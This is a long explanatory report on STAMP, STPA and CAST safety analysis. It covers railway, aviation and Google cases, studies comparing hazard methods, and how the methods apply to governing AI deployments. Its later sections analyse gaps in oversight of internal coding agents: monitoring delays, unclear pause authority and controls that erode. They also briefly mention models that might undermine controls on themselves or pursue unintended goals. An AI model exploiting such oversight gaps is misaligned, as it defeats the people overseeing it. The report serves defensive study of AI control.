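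### Managers, companies and regulators

The missing notice belonged to a higher loop, in which engineers supervise the rightsizer. Leveson extends the same diagram upwards to cover a whole industry. Each controller is part of the process controlled by the level above, which sends commands down and receives feedback.

On the railway, the guard supervises the door controller. Operations managers give the guard procedures and receive reports of problems. Company executives set the managers' budgets and safety policy, and receive audits and risk assessments. A regulator sets standards for the company and learns about incidents, and a legislature gives the regulator its powers. The four headings apply at these levels too. A manager might never order a repair, order the wrong one or order it too late, and a regulator might end extra inspections too soon.

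Every level also needs a process model. The manager of an oil refinery needs to know what condition its safety equipment is in and how well its workers are trained. The chief executive needs less detail about each refinery but a view of all of them. Feedback often involves a choice between speed and accuracy. In a public water supply, measuring the remaining chlorine gives a quick sign of possible contamination, while testing samples for bacteria takes longer but is more reliable.

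Leveson draws separate hierarchies for the people who develop a system and the people who operate it, because safety information has to pass between the two groups. For example, the engineers who designed early pacemakers assumed that the patient would be an adult lying quietly in a doctor's office while the device was programmed. When doctors began giving pacemakers to children, that assumption no longer held, and the safety analysis needed to be repeated.

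Developers can also have a wrong model of their own organisation. A typing error in a data file sent a rocket carrying a US Milstar satellite off course, and the satellite was lost. Several groups were responsible for testing, but none had tested the software with the actual file, and each thought that another had.

A company can exercise control in this sense without rigid orders. It can set objectives and let staff decide how to meet them, provided that it finds out whether they succeed. Leveson also does not insist on government regulation, as long as someone is clearly responsible for each constraint.

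### After an accident

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory) applies the model to past accidents. Investigators start with the events closest to the loss, then identify the hazard and draw the control structure that should have prevented it. They examine the physical equipment first and work upwards, asking what each controller did and why it seemed reasonable at the time. They also look at how the controllers communicated and how the structure had changed over the years. They make recommendations only after completing these steps.

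Leveson uses STAMP to explain why two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq on 14 April 1994, killing all 26 people on board. The weather was clear, the pilots were experienced, and the identification and communication equipment was apparently working. The shootdown violated the constraint that aircraft must not fire on friendly forces.

The F-15s had new jam-resistant radios whose transmissions the helicopters could not receive. The F-15 pilots had instructions to switch to an older mode for certain types of aircraft, but the list left out Black Hawks. A surveillance officer thought her responsibility for tracking aircraft ended at the 36th parallel, while the controller for the area to the north, where the helicopters were flying, thought the officer was tracking aircraft there too. An Army base managed the helicopters' flights while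 an Air Force base managed everything else in that airspace, and the two shared a commander only much higher in the chain of command.

The official investigation identified 130 factors. Only one person faced a court martial, which ended in an acquittal. Leveson argues that such accidents have no single root cause, and that looking for one encourages investigators to stop at whoever was closest to the event. The argument is persuasive here, since punishing the pilots would not have corrected the radio list. But investigators still have to decide which of the 130 factors to fix first, and the diagram does not determine the order.

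Google uses CAST for less deadly problems as well, including an incident involving misnamed cities in Google Maps.

### Is everything control?

Leveson and Thomas count even workplace culture and self-interest as means of control. A critic could object that this definition is so broad that investigators can describe any accident as a failure of control, which means no accident could count against the theory. Perrow's theory has a similar weakness.

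Leveson and Thomas use a narrower test when they draw a control structure. A controller makes decisions to achieve a goal, has authority over what it controls, and typically supervises it. Influence alone is not enough. For example, air traffic controllers have to respond when pilots declare an emergency, but the pilots do not control them. Falzone and Treynor Sloss list four conditions for a controller, which Leveson adapted from Ashby: a goal, a way to affect the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. Engineers can check each condition. The quota rightsizer met the first three but not the fourth, because it had a faulty view of the services it managed.

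This reply works for managers and regulators but not for culture, which has no authority and observes nothing. It seems better to treat culture as an influence on controllers than as a form of control. Even in its narrow form, STAMP is mainly a way to describe accidents, and it makes few predictions that an accident could contradict. STPA is easier to test, because researchers can compare the hazards it finds with those that other methods find.

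A more practical objection is that two analysts can draw different structures for the same system. One might place the guard above the door controller, and the other might place them side by side. Thomas acknowledged in 2012 that people had been applying STPA without rigorous procedures. His lists of contexts are a partial answer, because analysts who start with the same hazards, commands and variables will generate the same combinations. Leveson and Thomas add that mistakes about who controls whom usually make little difference. An analyst who labels a command as feedback will miss it in step 3, but should reach the same scenario in step 4 by considering what happens when feedback is late or missing.

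Both answers apply only to what is already in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas say that the four types of unsafe control action are provably complete, but this covers only the commands someone has thought to include. An analyst who leaves out the platform doors will miss the case of the passenger in the gap. ICAO's guidance also warns that it can be hard to model how front-line workers adapt to conditions. If guards routinely override a faulty door sensor to keep trains on time, a structure based on the rule book will be wrong.

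Analysts can reduce this problem by asking staff how they actually work and by having two teams draw the structure separately. Differences between the drawings may themselves be useful. If the surveillance officer and the controller over Iraq had each drawn who was tracking the helicopters, their drawings would have differed.

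## How well hazard analysis finds hazards

A good hazard analysis finds most of the real hazards in a design and few false ones. A missed hazard may injure someone, and a false one makes engineers spend money guarding against something that will not happen. Most importantly, the analysis should lead to fewer accidents. It should also cost less than the losses it prevents, and a second competent analyst should arrive at much the same list of hazards.

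Researchers have mostly measured how many hazards a method finds. Even this is difficult, because nobody has a complete list of a real system's hazards. Researchers have to compare the results with a substitute, such as an expert's list or the combined findings of several methods.

### Three methods in a classroom

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis using 21 students at the University of Stuttgart, randomly assigned to three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, on a different system each time: an automatic train door, anti-lock brakes, and a device that warns pilots of a possible collision. The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis, and each group agreed on a single list of safety requirements for the software.

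| Method | Mean recall | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 |

In this experiment, recall means a group's share of all the requirements that the three groups reported for the same system. STPA's score does not mean that it found 44% of the hazards, because hazards that every group missed are not counted. The three mean scores add up to exactly 1, which suggests that the researchers added the lists together without removing duplicates, unless no two groups ever reported the same requirement. In effect, recall compares the lengths of the lists. The STPA lists were about a third longer than the FMEA lists and nearly twice as long as the fault tree lists, but the experiment did not score how many entries were wrong.

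The averages and spreads in the paper imply that STPA's lowest score was higher than the highest score of either other method. But there were only nine lists, three for each method. No two groups used the same method on the same system, so the experiment cannot show whether, given the same system, another STPA group would have written the same requirements.

The STPA groups' extra time explains part of the difference. At their average rate, the FMEA groups would have reached a recall of about 0.40 in 116 minutes. But they stopped an average of 26 minutes early, perhaps because they had run out of ideas. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more if they had had longer.

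The students did not know what the researchers expected, which makes the result more trustworthy. However, two details of the experiment slightly favour STPA. The researchers took their list of requirement types partly from Leveson's book, and one of the three people who piloted the experiment and suggested changes developed STPA software.

### Two analysts and one braking system

Sulaman and colleagues compared STPA and FMEA on a system that warns a driver of a likely collision and then brakes. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. A colleague who had not read the results then applied FMEA to the same documents, and the two analyses took about the same time. STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers counted 13 as shared, so there were 30 distinct hazards, nine found only by STPA and eight only by FMEA.

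Only the STPA analyst listed the case where the signal to switch off the engine never arrives, so the engine keeps driving the car while the brakes are on. Only the FMEA analyst listed a failure to switch from automatic to manual braking, which had one of the highest priority scores in that analysis.

Sulaman and colleagues called the results similar because the two lists were almost the same length and contained much the same kinds of hazard. FMEA found about as many software errors as STPA did, although supporters of STPA had said that older methods cannot identify them. STPA found two hazards that FMEA missed, both involving interactions between components, and it gave more detailed causes. Neither analyst found a human error, perhaps because the driver has little to do in this system.

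The two methods found similar numbers of hazards, but they are not interchangeable. An engineer who used only STPA would have missed eight of the 30 hazards, and one who used only FMEA would have missed at least nine. The second figure is probably 11, because the researchers' table matches the 13 shared FMEA entries to only 11 STPA hazards, two of which each correspond to two FMEA entries.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many hazards both analysts missed. FMEA found half of STPA's 22 hazards. If it also found half of all the hazards in the system, then its 19 distinct hazards imply a total of about 38. The two analyses found 30 between them, so both missed about eight. The true total could be higher if the same hazards are hard to spot with both methods, or lower if the methods lead people to look in different places.

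The study had one analyst for each method, so some of the difference may come from the analysts. The FMEA analyst had about 20 years of industry experience, while the STPA analyst was a doctoral student. Two people using the same method might have disagreed just as much.

Sulaman and colleagues point out that earlier comparisons came from people involved in developing STPA, and these were more favourable to it. In one, a team that included Leveson and Thomas reported that STPA found every cause in the existing fault trees for a Japanese cargo spacecraft, as well as others. In another, Leveson and co-authors found 19 safety requirements that were missing from the official analysis of a procedure for changing altitude over the ocean.

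### The advantage of going second

Leveson and her colleagues applied STPA to an aircraft braking system that an aerospace standard uses as its worked example, and found hazards that the standard's methods left out. In *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, Ladkin (2014) pointed out that an analyst who reworks a published example is almost certain to find something new.

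Ladkin, a professor at Bielefeld University, agreed that FMEA and fault trees, as engineers usually apply them, miss important hazards. In 2008, for example, a faulty unit on an Airbus A330 sent false spikes of data. The flight control computer accepted them as real, and the aircraft pitched suddenly, injuring people on board. Ladkin argued that the usual methods had not identified this danger and could not have.

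In 2010 Daniel Jackson took an example from Leveson's book and used Alloy, a language for modelling and checking software designs, to find problems that STPA had not. Jan Sanders, in Ladkin's group, then applied a method called OHA and found more that Jackson seemed to have missed. Ladkin was doubtful about what this showed. The results are good evidence against any claim that STPA finds everything, but poor evidence that Alloy or OHA is better, because each analyst started with a problem that someone else had already worked through. Ladkin thought engineers could gain a lot just by adding completeness checks to FMEA and fault trees, without learning a new theory of accidents.

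A fairer comparison uses separate teams. In *Systems Thinking Applied to Automation and Workplace Safety*, Peper (2017) compared STPA with the standard risk assessment at an aerospace company that was partly automating a manufacturing process. The two teams had few members in common and worked months apart. A company expert led the standard assessment, and a newly trained employee led the STPA analysis, which should have put it at a disadvantage.

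Peper concluded that STPA was better suited to modern factories. But he and the company had chosen to compare the methods by whether they covered software flaws, the role of management, and the reasons behind people's mistakes. Leveson, who supervised the thesis, designed STPA to cover these things. The result shows that STPA has a wider scope than the standard method, but it is weaker evidence that STPA finds more of the hazards that both methods look for.

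### Whether analysts agree

Hulme, Stanton and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods*, tested STPA and two other systems methods, EAST-BL and Net-HARMS. They measured one form of reliability (whether the same person got the same results on a second occasion) and validity (how closely the results matched a reference analysis). Their scoring counted false alarms as well as missed risks.

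STPA found the most risks, but reliability and validity were only weak to moderate for all three methods, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. This is a reason for caution about the Stuttgart experiment, because a method can list the most risks without being measurably more accurate.

Suppose an expert picks out 20 real risks from 100 possible ones. If an analyst also picks 20 and gets 10 right, the correlation between their selections is about 0.38. To reach 0.8, which the same research group has treated as acceptable, the analyst would have to get about 17 right.

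The group has also tested methods for analysing past accidents, including CAST, the version of STAMP for investigations. For *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023), 30 safety specialists analysed the 2018 crash in which an automated Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, then repeated the analysis four weeks later. Their consistency was again weak to moderate. In a subsample of ten, analysts agreed with each other significantly more when they used CAST than when they used AcciMap or AcciNet. This result is more believable because Paul Salmon, who helped run the workshops, also helped create AcciNet, which did worse than CAST.

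The test was easier than a real investigation because the researchers gave the analysts a finished control structure and a list of 17 contributing factors to classify. Agreement would probably be lower if each analyst had to draw the structure first. In an earlier study of a South Korean ferry disaster, analysts' lists of causes overlapped by 65% when they used CAST and 38% when they used AcciMap.

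Teams may do better than individuals. In *Network hazard Analysis and Risk Management Systems risk assessment validation*, people who used Net-HARMS alone matched an expert's analysis poorly, but their combined results matched it significantly better. The students in Stuttgart also combined their answers, so their scores are weak evidence of how one engineer would do alone. According to the 2023 paper, combining lists collects false alarms as well as real hazards. A team therefore has to check each entry.

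### Google's results

Google first used STPA in 2020, in a pilot where two engineers spent five months part-time analysing the reliability of a service. Tim Falzone of Google and John Thomas, Leveson's co-author on the STPA handbook, reported in 2021 that the engineers had found defects, and that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. Falzone and Thomas made this judgement in hindsight, and did not compare the results with what the same engineers would have found in five months of ordinary design review.

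*STPA for Software Systems* (Klein, Holthaus and Barroso, 2025) describes a better example, because Google's engineers found the flaw before the system was built. An outside company regularly sends Google Maps an updated list of closed roads. A program was to compare each list with the previous one and pass on only the changes. Suppose 25th Street closes, but the instruction to mark it as closed never takes effect. The next list still includes 25th Street, so the program finds no change and never resends the instruction. Maps keeps showing the street as open, even though every component works as designed. The engineers changed the design so that the program also receives feedback about which closures Maps is showing.

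The analysis took 26 hours of engineers' time, and Klein and colleagues estimate that fixing the flaw after launch would have taken months. They say that because of STPA, the incident "never happened". The flaw was clearly real, but ordinary testing might also have caught it before any driver noticed.

Other analyses have also taken little time. *STPA for Program Management* (2025) describes a roughly 50-hour analysis of a training programme and calls the result accurate but not exhaustive. These figures leave out the time needed to learn the method. Holthaus says in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a two-day course was too short for people to learn to draw useful control structures. Only about half of those who registered for the first three-day workshop came, and most people who attended did not go on to analyse their own systems. Google's difficulties suggest that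 STPA needs very experienced analysts, at least for complicated software, although Sulaman and colleagues thought it did not.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who promote STPA. Falzone leads engineering teams at Google that use it, and Klein and Holthaus teach it, including at a 2026 workshop with Thomas called *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*. Klein said on a Google podcast that he had once been an STPA "hater", which makes his support slightly more credible, but he is still assessing his own work.

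### Hazards found and accidents prevented

The many published case studies do not solve these problems, even taken together. Patriarca and colleagues (2021) reviewed the academic literature on STAMP, STPA and CAST in *The past and present of System-Theoretic Accident Model And Processes (STAMP)*. They found that some papers omitted steps or results, many modified the methods, and most showed no visible industry involvement. Readers cannot check an analysis with missing steps, and success with a modified method may not carry over to the original.

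The table shows what the main tests of STPA measured.

| Study | Number of hazards | False alarms | Agreement | Time | Accidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdulkhaleq and Wagner | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Sulaman and colleagues | Yes | No | Only between methods | Roughly | No |
| Hulme and colleagues (2022) | Yes | Yes | Same analyst, twice | No | No |
| Google's pilot | Yes | No | No | Yes | Judged in hindsight |

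The evidence supports using STPA to look for hazards. Students wrote longer lists with it, researchers with no stake in it found hazards that FMEA had missed, and Google's engineers used it to correct a real design flaw. But the evidence does not justify abandoning FMEA and fault trees, or relying on one person's list from any method. Using two methods and more than one analyst seems sensible where a serious accident is possible.

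None of these studies compares accident rates with and without STPA, and finding more hazards does not guarantee fewer accidents. The extra hazards may be very unlikely to cause harm, or nobody may act on them, as happened with Mars Polar Lander's false touchdown signal.

Serious aviation accidents are too rare for a practical trial of STPA, but software outages are common enough. Suppose a company's services each have a major outage every two years on average, and that STPA would halve the rate. If the company analyzed about 95 randomly chosen services with STPA and kept its usual methods for another 95, it would have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference within a year. At 50 hours each, the analyses would take fewer than 5,000 hours, which a company the size of Google could easily spare.

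## The case for governing AI as a whole system

The argument for applying these methods to AI has three premises:

1. AI does harm through a deployment, which is a model in use together with the tools, people and institutions around it.
2. Controls outside the model can limit that harm.
3. Established methods such as STPA can reveal which controls are missing.

If all three are true, companies and governments should govern the deployment as well as the model. Some supporters go further and would give up on making the models themselves safe, but that position needs a much stronger argument.

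### Harm through a deployment

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology made an early version of the case in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, including that highly reliable software can be unsafe and that blame gets in the way of learning from accidents.

One of Dobbe's examples is software that predicts crime. Developers can adjust its model to pass a statistical test of fairness. But if police already patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily than others, they will make more arrests there, and developers may train the next model on the arrest records. Most of this reinforcing loop lies outside the model.

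In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of childcare benefit fraud, with the help of a system that classified people by risk. Dobbe judges the system by the four conditions for a controller. It could affect what officials did, but it relied on improper information, had no model of what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguard against making one. A more accurate system would have accused fewer innocent families, but those still wrongly accused would have needed a way to challenge the decision.

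Both of these systems had a narrow purpose, and the premise is harder to defend for general-purpose models. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that such a model can be dangerous because of what it can do, whatever its developer intended, and that the danger can begin during development. For example, someone might steal a model and use it to develop biological weapons, and the developer's rules for customers would not restrain the thief.

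Even then, the model does harm only in combination with other things, such as a gap in the company's security and, later, the thief's access to a laboratory and materials. But no customer or product has to be involved, so the premise holds only if "deployment" includes the developer's own training and internal use of a model. Evaluators also have to measure what the model can do before they can judge the safeguards, because security that is adequate for a model that writes mediocre poetry may be far too weak for one that can help design a pathogen.

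General-purpose models also have more uses than anyone can list. Thomas's train door had four commands and 324 contexts, whereas an agent with a computer can attempt much of what an office worker does. Dobbe called large language models "unsafe by design" because they are so flexible and developers struggle to set reasonable safety requirements for them. That label is hard to reconcile with the rest of Dobbe's argument. If safety is a property of the whole system, a model on its own is neither safe nor unsafe, and one that drafts letters for a careful editor may do no harm.

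Analysts can avoid part of the problem by starting from losses, as STPA does. A company that wants to prevent large mistaken payments can require approval for any payment above £500, without knowing which task might lead an agent to make one. This works when the harm has to pass through a point that someone controls. It works less well for bad medical advice, which a reader may act on at home. Dobbe warned that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily to AI, and suggested that they could help people decide whether to use AI at all.

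### Safe AI and safe use of AI

Suppose a landlord wants a model to control the hot water in a block of flats. The landlord could aim for safe AI by having engineers train and test the model until they trust it never to choose a scalding temperature. Or the landlord could aim for safe use of AI by fitting each shower with a valve that shuts off scalding water whatever the model does.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that engineers should concentrate on safe use. They want engineers to treat models as untrusted parts and check or guard them from outside while they run. They also want developers to stop trying to align models, that is, to train them to pursue the goals people intend. One of their reasons is that a language model has a huge number of defects, each rare.

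Suppose a model has 10,000 defects, each of which causes a serious error once in every 100 million requests. Together they cause one error in every 10,000 requests. A team that tests 10,000 requests will find about one defect, and fixing it leaves 9,999.

This is a good argument against relying on training alone. The advice to abandon alignment is much weaker, partly because outside checks have limits, as Bloomfield and Rushby concede. In a self-driving car, conventional software can guard some of the AI. As AI does more of a system's work, the checks increasingly need AI too, and for a general-purpose assistant it is hard even to specify a correct answer. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want checkers that differ from the models they check and are demonstrably more reliable. Someone then has to make the checking model trustworthy, which is the same kind of problem as making the original model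 trustworthy. It may be easier, since deciding whether a manager approved a payment is simpler than running an accounts department.

They also concede that harm can come from a system's abilities rather than its errors, as when someone uses a model to research a biological weapon. A filter outside the model can block some of these requests, and a model trained to refuse can stop some that the filter misses, so a developer has little reason to give up either.

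In October 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby thought that artificial general intelligence was remote and that attention to existential risk was a distraction from nearer threats. That forecast has dated quickly. Thirteen months later METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, was measuring how much AI had already sped up research at Anthropic (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Although the case for outside checks does not depend on the forecast, the case against alignment partly does, because outside checks may become harder to build as models become more capable.

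### Assurance cases

Bloomfield and Rushby want regulators to encourage assurance cases for deployed systems. An assurance case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims, gives evidence for each, and says what would make it false.

For example, a company might claim that an agent can pay its suppliers without causing a serious loss. The table shows part of a possible case.

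| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot pay a new supplier without approval | Tests with 200 invented suppliers | Staff approve requests without reading them |
| Mistakes cannot cost more than £5,000 a day | A limit in the bank's own software | A manager raises the limit for a busy week |
| The company notices mistakes within a day | Staff found all 20 errors planted in a trial | The number of payments doubles but the number of staff does not |

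This evidence shows that the damage from the agent's mistakes is limited, but it doesn't explain why the agent makes them. A reader can see how the parts of the case support each other. For example, if staff stop reading the requests, the bank's limit still applies. The case covers only the stated use, so the company would have to revise it before letting the agent sign contracts.

The main weakness of an assurance case is that the company writing it usually wants to launch the product. The experts who studied Mars Polar Lander's descent accepted the contractor's account of the testing, so they dismissed the fault that probably destroyed the lander. An assurance case therefore needs a reviewer with the time, access and motivation to look for flaws in it.

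Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, sets out eight numbered claims about the danger from misaligned models. Some concern the models themselves, such as the claim that they are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities. Others concern the models' surroundings, such as the claim that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known misalignment. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment. This review may find mistakes, but it is not independent, because the assessment is about Claude models.

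### Three methods applied to an AI developer

Carlucci and colleagues tested whether established methods can reveal missing controls at an AI company. They looked at coding agents that a frontier developer uses internally and gives access to its own software. Because outsiders cannot see all of a company's controls, the researchers modelled a generic developer based on laws, research, and safety policies and reports from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They assumed that the developer already monitors its agents, limits what they can reach, and has people review their code.

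One method was STECA (System-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), which looks for missing controllers, duties and feedback in a description of how a system should operate. Developers do not publish such a description in one place, so Carlucci and colleagues assembled one from the public documents. They found about 50 gaps or inconsistencies. The documents covered monitoring and code review in some detail but were vaguer about who was in charge.

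| Duty | Who performs it, according to the documents |
|---|---|
| Review code before it joins the shared software | Human code reviewers |
| Investigate serious alerts | Safety and incident-response staff |
| Allow temporary internal use of a model before a full audit | A senior safety officer |
| Decide what sensitive resources the model may use as its role grows | Not stated |
| Assess catastrophic risk from internal use and summarise it each quarter | Not stated |
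| Pause, restrict or replace a model that staff no longer trust | Not stated |
| Report safety incidents to the regulator | Not stated |

Carlucci and colleagues claim only that the public record does not name the people who do these jobs. A company may still have someone doing each one. The missing names matter most for duties the law imposes, since a regulator needs to know who is responsible for them.

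The documents also describe mechanisms that restrict agents, but not who keeps the policies up to date. Reviewers usually judge one change at a time. They might allow an agent to use one more database every week, each time for a good reason. By the end of the year, it would have access to 52 more databases, though no one had decided it should have that many.

Carlucci and colleagues add that the documents specify who can expand a deployment but not who can scale it back. This seems slightly overstated, because their own list of controls lets the senior safety officer "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. The clearer gap is that the public documents do not specify who can pause a model that is already running. An engineer who sees something alarming on a Saturday night needs to know this.

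The researchers used STPA to examine how the safety team, the company's engineers and the agent control the shared software. One unsafe control action is sending the command to stop the agent too late. This could happen because the safety team receives the warning late, or because it sees the problem immediately but has to wait for approval.

With the 30-minute monitoring delay mentioned earlier, an agent that takes one action every 20 seconds can take 90 actions before a person reviews the warning. If the reviewer then needs 20 minutes to get permission to stop the agent, it can take another 60. Better monitoring might reduce the first 90 actions but not the next 60. The company could prevent most of those 60 by letting the reviewer stop the agent without asking, as sailors on an aircraft carrier's deck can halt flying. Carlucci and colleagues derive a more general requirement from the same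 hazard, which is that the company must slow agents down or hold back their output if they work faster than the people and software overseeing them can respond.

Delay also has causes that software cannot fix. The person who should stop the agent may worry about the cost, assume a colleague is handling the problem, or be less willing to act after a false alarm. A language model generated about 250 detailed scenarios for the study, and another instance of the model grouped them into 35 general types, including these three.

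The FRAM analysis instead examined whether controls that work as designed could still weaken through ordinary use. The company's policies set the agents' permissions, the rules for code review and the thresholds for alerts. The people who adjust these policies all face pressure to save time and reduce false alarms, so the controls could loosen together.

Suppose three independent checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, so that 1 in 1,000 gets past all three. If the same pressures double each check's miss rate to 20%, 8 in 1,000 will get through. Each team would see its own check's miss rate double, but the whole system's miss rate would rise eightfold.

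The researchers found three other ways for controls to weaken. When a new model replaces an old one, monitoring that suited the old model may not suit the new one. As agents write more of the company's code and tests, their work becomes part of the standard for judging later work. And a reviewer who reads an agent's explanation alongside its code may check that the two match instead of judging the code independently. The company could reduce the risk from new models by retesting its monitoring on each one before staff start using it.

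### How much the study shows

Carlucci and colleagues say that other analysts could reasonably draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They kept their models simple, and warn that using language models to suggest scenarios may have skewed the results. FRAM is meant for observing work as people actually do it, but the researchers had only descriptions of how it should be done. The method also assumes that nothing in the system is deliberately working against the controls.

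They did not confirm that any of the problems occur at a real company, and they declined to rank them, because that would require private data on incidents, alerts and reviews. They also discarded two of their FRAM findings, one because it was unrealistic given the assumed safeguards and the other because it amounted to ordinary software quality control. Reporting this makes the remaining findings more credible.

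The study has no comparison group, so it is still unknown whether the methods are better than an ordinary audit. An experienced auditor with the same documents might also have noticed that nobody was responsible for reporting incidents. The methods clearly produced good questions to ask a developer, and most of them would not have come up in tests of the model alone.

### Controls that people stop using

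A control can have someone responsible for it and still be useless. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) examines a simple loop in which people supervise a system that contains AI, and lists what could go wrong in each part. The problems can come from the people supervising or from the AI, which may pursue a different goal from the one its developers think they trained it to pursue.

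One such cause is dependence. Suppose a hospital uses a model to schedule its operating theatres and closes the office that used to do the work. The model's off switch still works, but after a year no one on staff can produce a schedule, so managers hesitate to use the switch. An analyst who recorded only that the switch existed would miss the problem. The hospital could check for it by turning the model off for a day and seeing whether staff can cope.

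People may also remove a safeguard because nothing has gone wrong. If a safeguard prevents one accident every ten years on average, a company that removes it still has about a 90% chance of getting through the next year safely. Its managers could easily conclude they had never needed it.

Supervisors can also misjudge the model's abilities. They may underestimate it and choose safeguards that are too weak, or rely on it for work it cannot do. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a review whenever the system changes, to catch weakened controls before they lead to an accident.

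Their analysis leaves out AI systems that interact with each other or improve themselves, and the separate loops through which managers and regulators exercise control. They tried it on only one invented case, an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in online chats. Sean Fillingham is an author of both this paper and the study of the generic developer, so the two do not support the approach independently.

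Barrett and colleagues also raise the most serious objection to the premise about outside controls. If people cannot control a sufficiently advanced AI system, no set of controls around it will be adequate. They reply that the analysis would still be useful, because it could show designers that they should not build the system. This reply is sensible, but it means that governance must also cover the decision whether to build a model.

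### What current rules require

California and the European Union already regulate more than the model itself. SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and assess the catastrophic risk from using their models internally. According to Carlucci and colleagues, developers must also summarise that risk every quarter, protect whistleblowers, and report safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if a threat is imminent.

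The EU's AI Act has separate categories for dangerous uses and dangerous capabilities, as Kierans and colleagues explain. A system that evaluates job candidates is high-risk because of how employers use it, while the general-purpose model it is built on may count as a systemic risk because of what it can do. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This is a reasonable answer to the objection about capability, because it lets regulators act before anyone has chosen a use. The amount of computing is only a rough guide, but the Act also lets regulators consider test results and the number of business users.

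The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on developers to assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control. The code, as quoted by Barrett and colleagues, defines loss of control as the risk of people becoming unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither set of rules defines loss of control precisely enough for consistent oversight, and that current regulation does not generally require data on whether controls are still working. For example, a safety framework published in January would not show that each reviewer had twice as many changes to check by June. They suggest tracking the time between an alert and a response, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions to the rules. Because some of these details could help an attacker, they recommend publishing summaries and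 giving the full data to an auditor in confidence.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Evaluators used to test a model mostly when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because some of the most serious risks arise when a company uses a model internally, and many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to put staff inside AI companies. But its reasoning is consistent with the findings about the generic developer, since a test of the finished model could have revealed few of them.

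METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes an earlier step in this direction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models so it could assess the risks from agents working inside the companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic went further and began giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the information and publish their conclusions. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that six METR staff are taking part and that Anthropic cannot veto their publications. Anthropic can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*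 (2026).

OpenAI followed in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their work is more limited. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo can publicly explain how its work was limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

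OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many researchers think the company's new safety programme falls far short of that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the programme does not meet the pledge, but welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do it.

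METR's early work at Anthropic shows that an outside assessor can reveal disagreements that readers would miss if they had only the company's own assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

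The same work shows how little the public may be able to check. METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about the pace of AI research at Anthropic, but that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was able to disclose the redactions, so readers know they are relying on its judgement.

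The assessors' independence is also unsettled. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess. But it acknowledges in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that there is no settled way to pay for their work. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm that will evaluate Anthropic's models, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for embedded evaluation.

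An assessor who can publish findings but cannot stop a deployment supplies feedback and is not a controller under Leveson and Thomas's definition. Someone with the authority to pause the model still has to act on that feedback.

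## A component that cannot be specified in advance

Systems engineering relies on specifying each part, testing a fair sample of its behaviour and freezing its design. Frontier models make each step harder, because developers can describe in general terms what they want from a model but cannot specify what it will do.

### No complete statement to check against

Engineers could decide what Thomas's train-door controller should do in every context they listed, but no one can do this for a language model. Even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 1,000^10, or 10^30, ten-word sequences.

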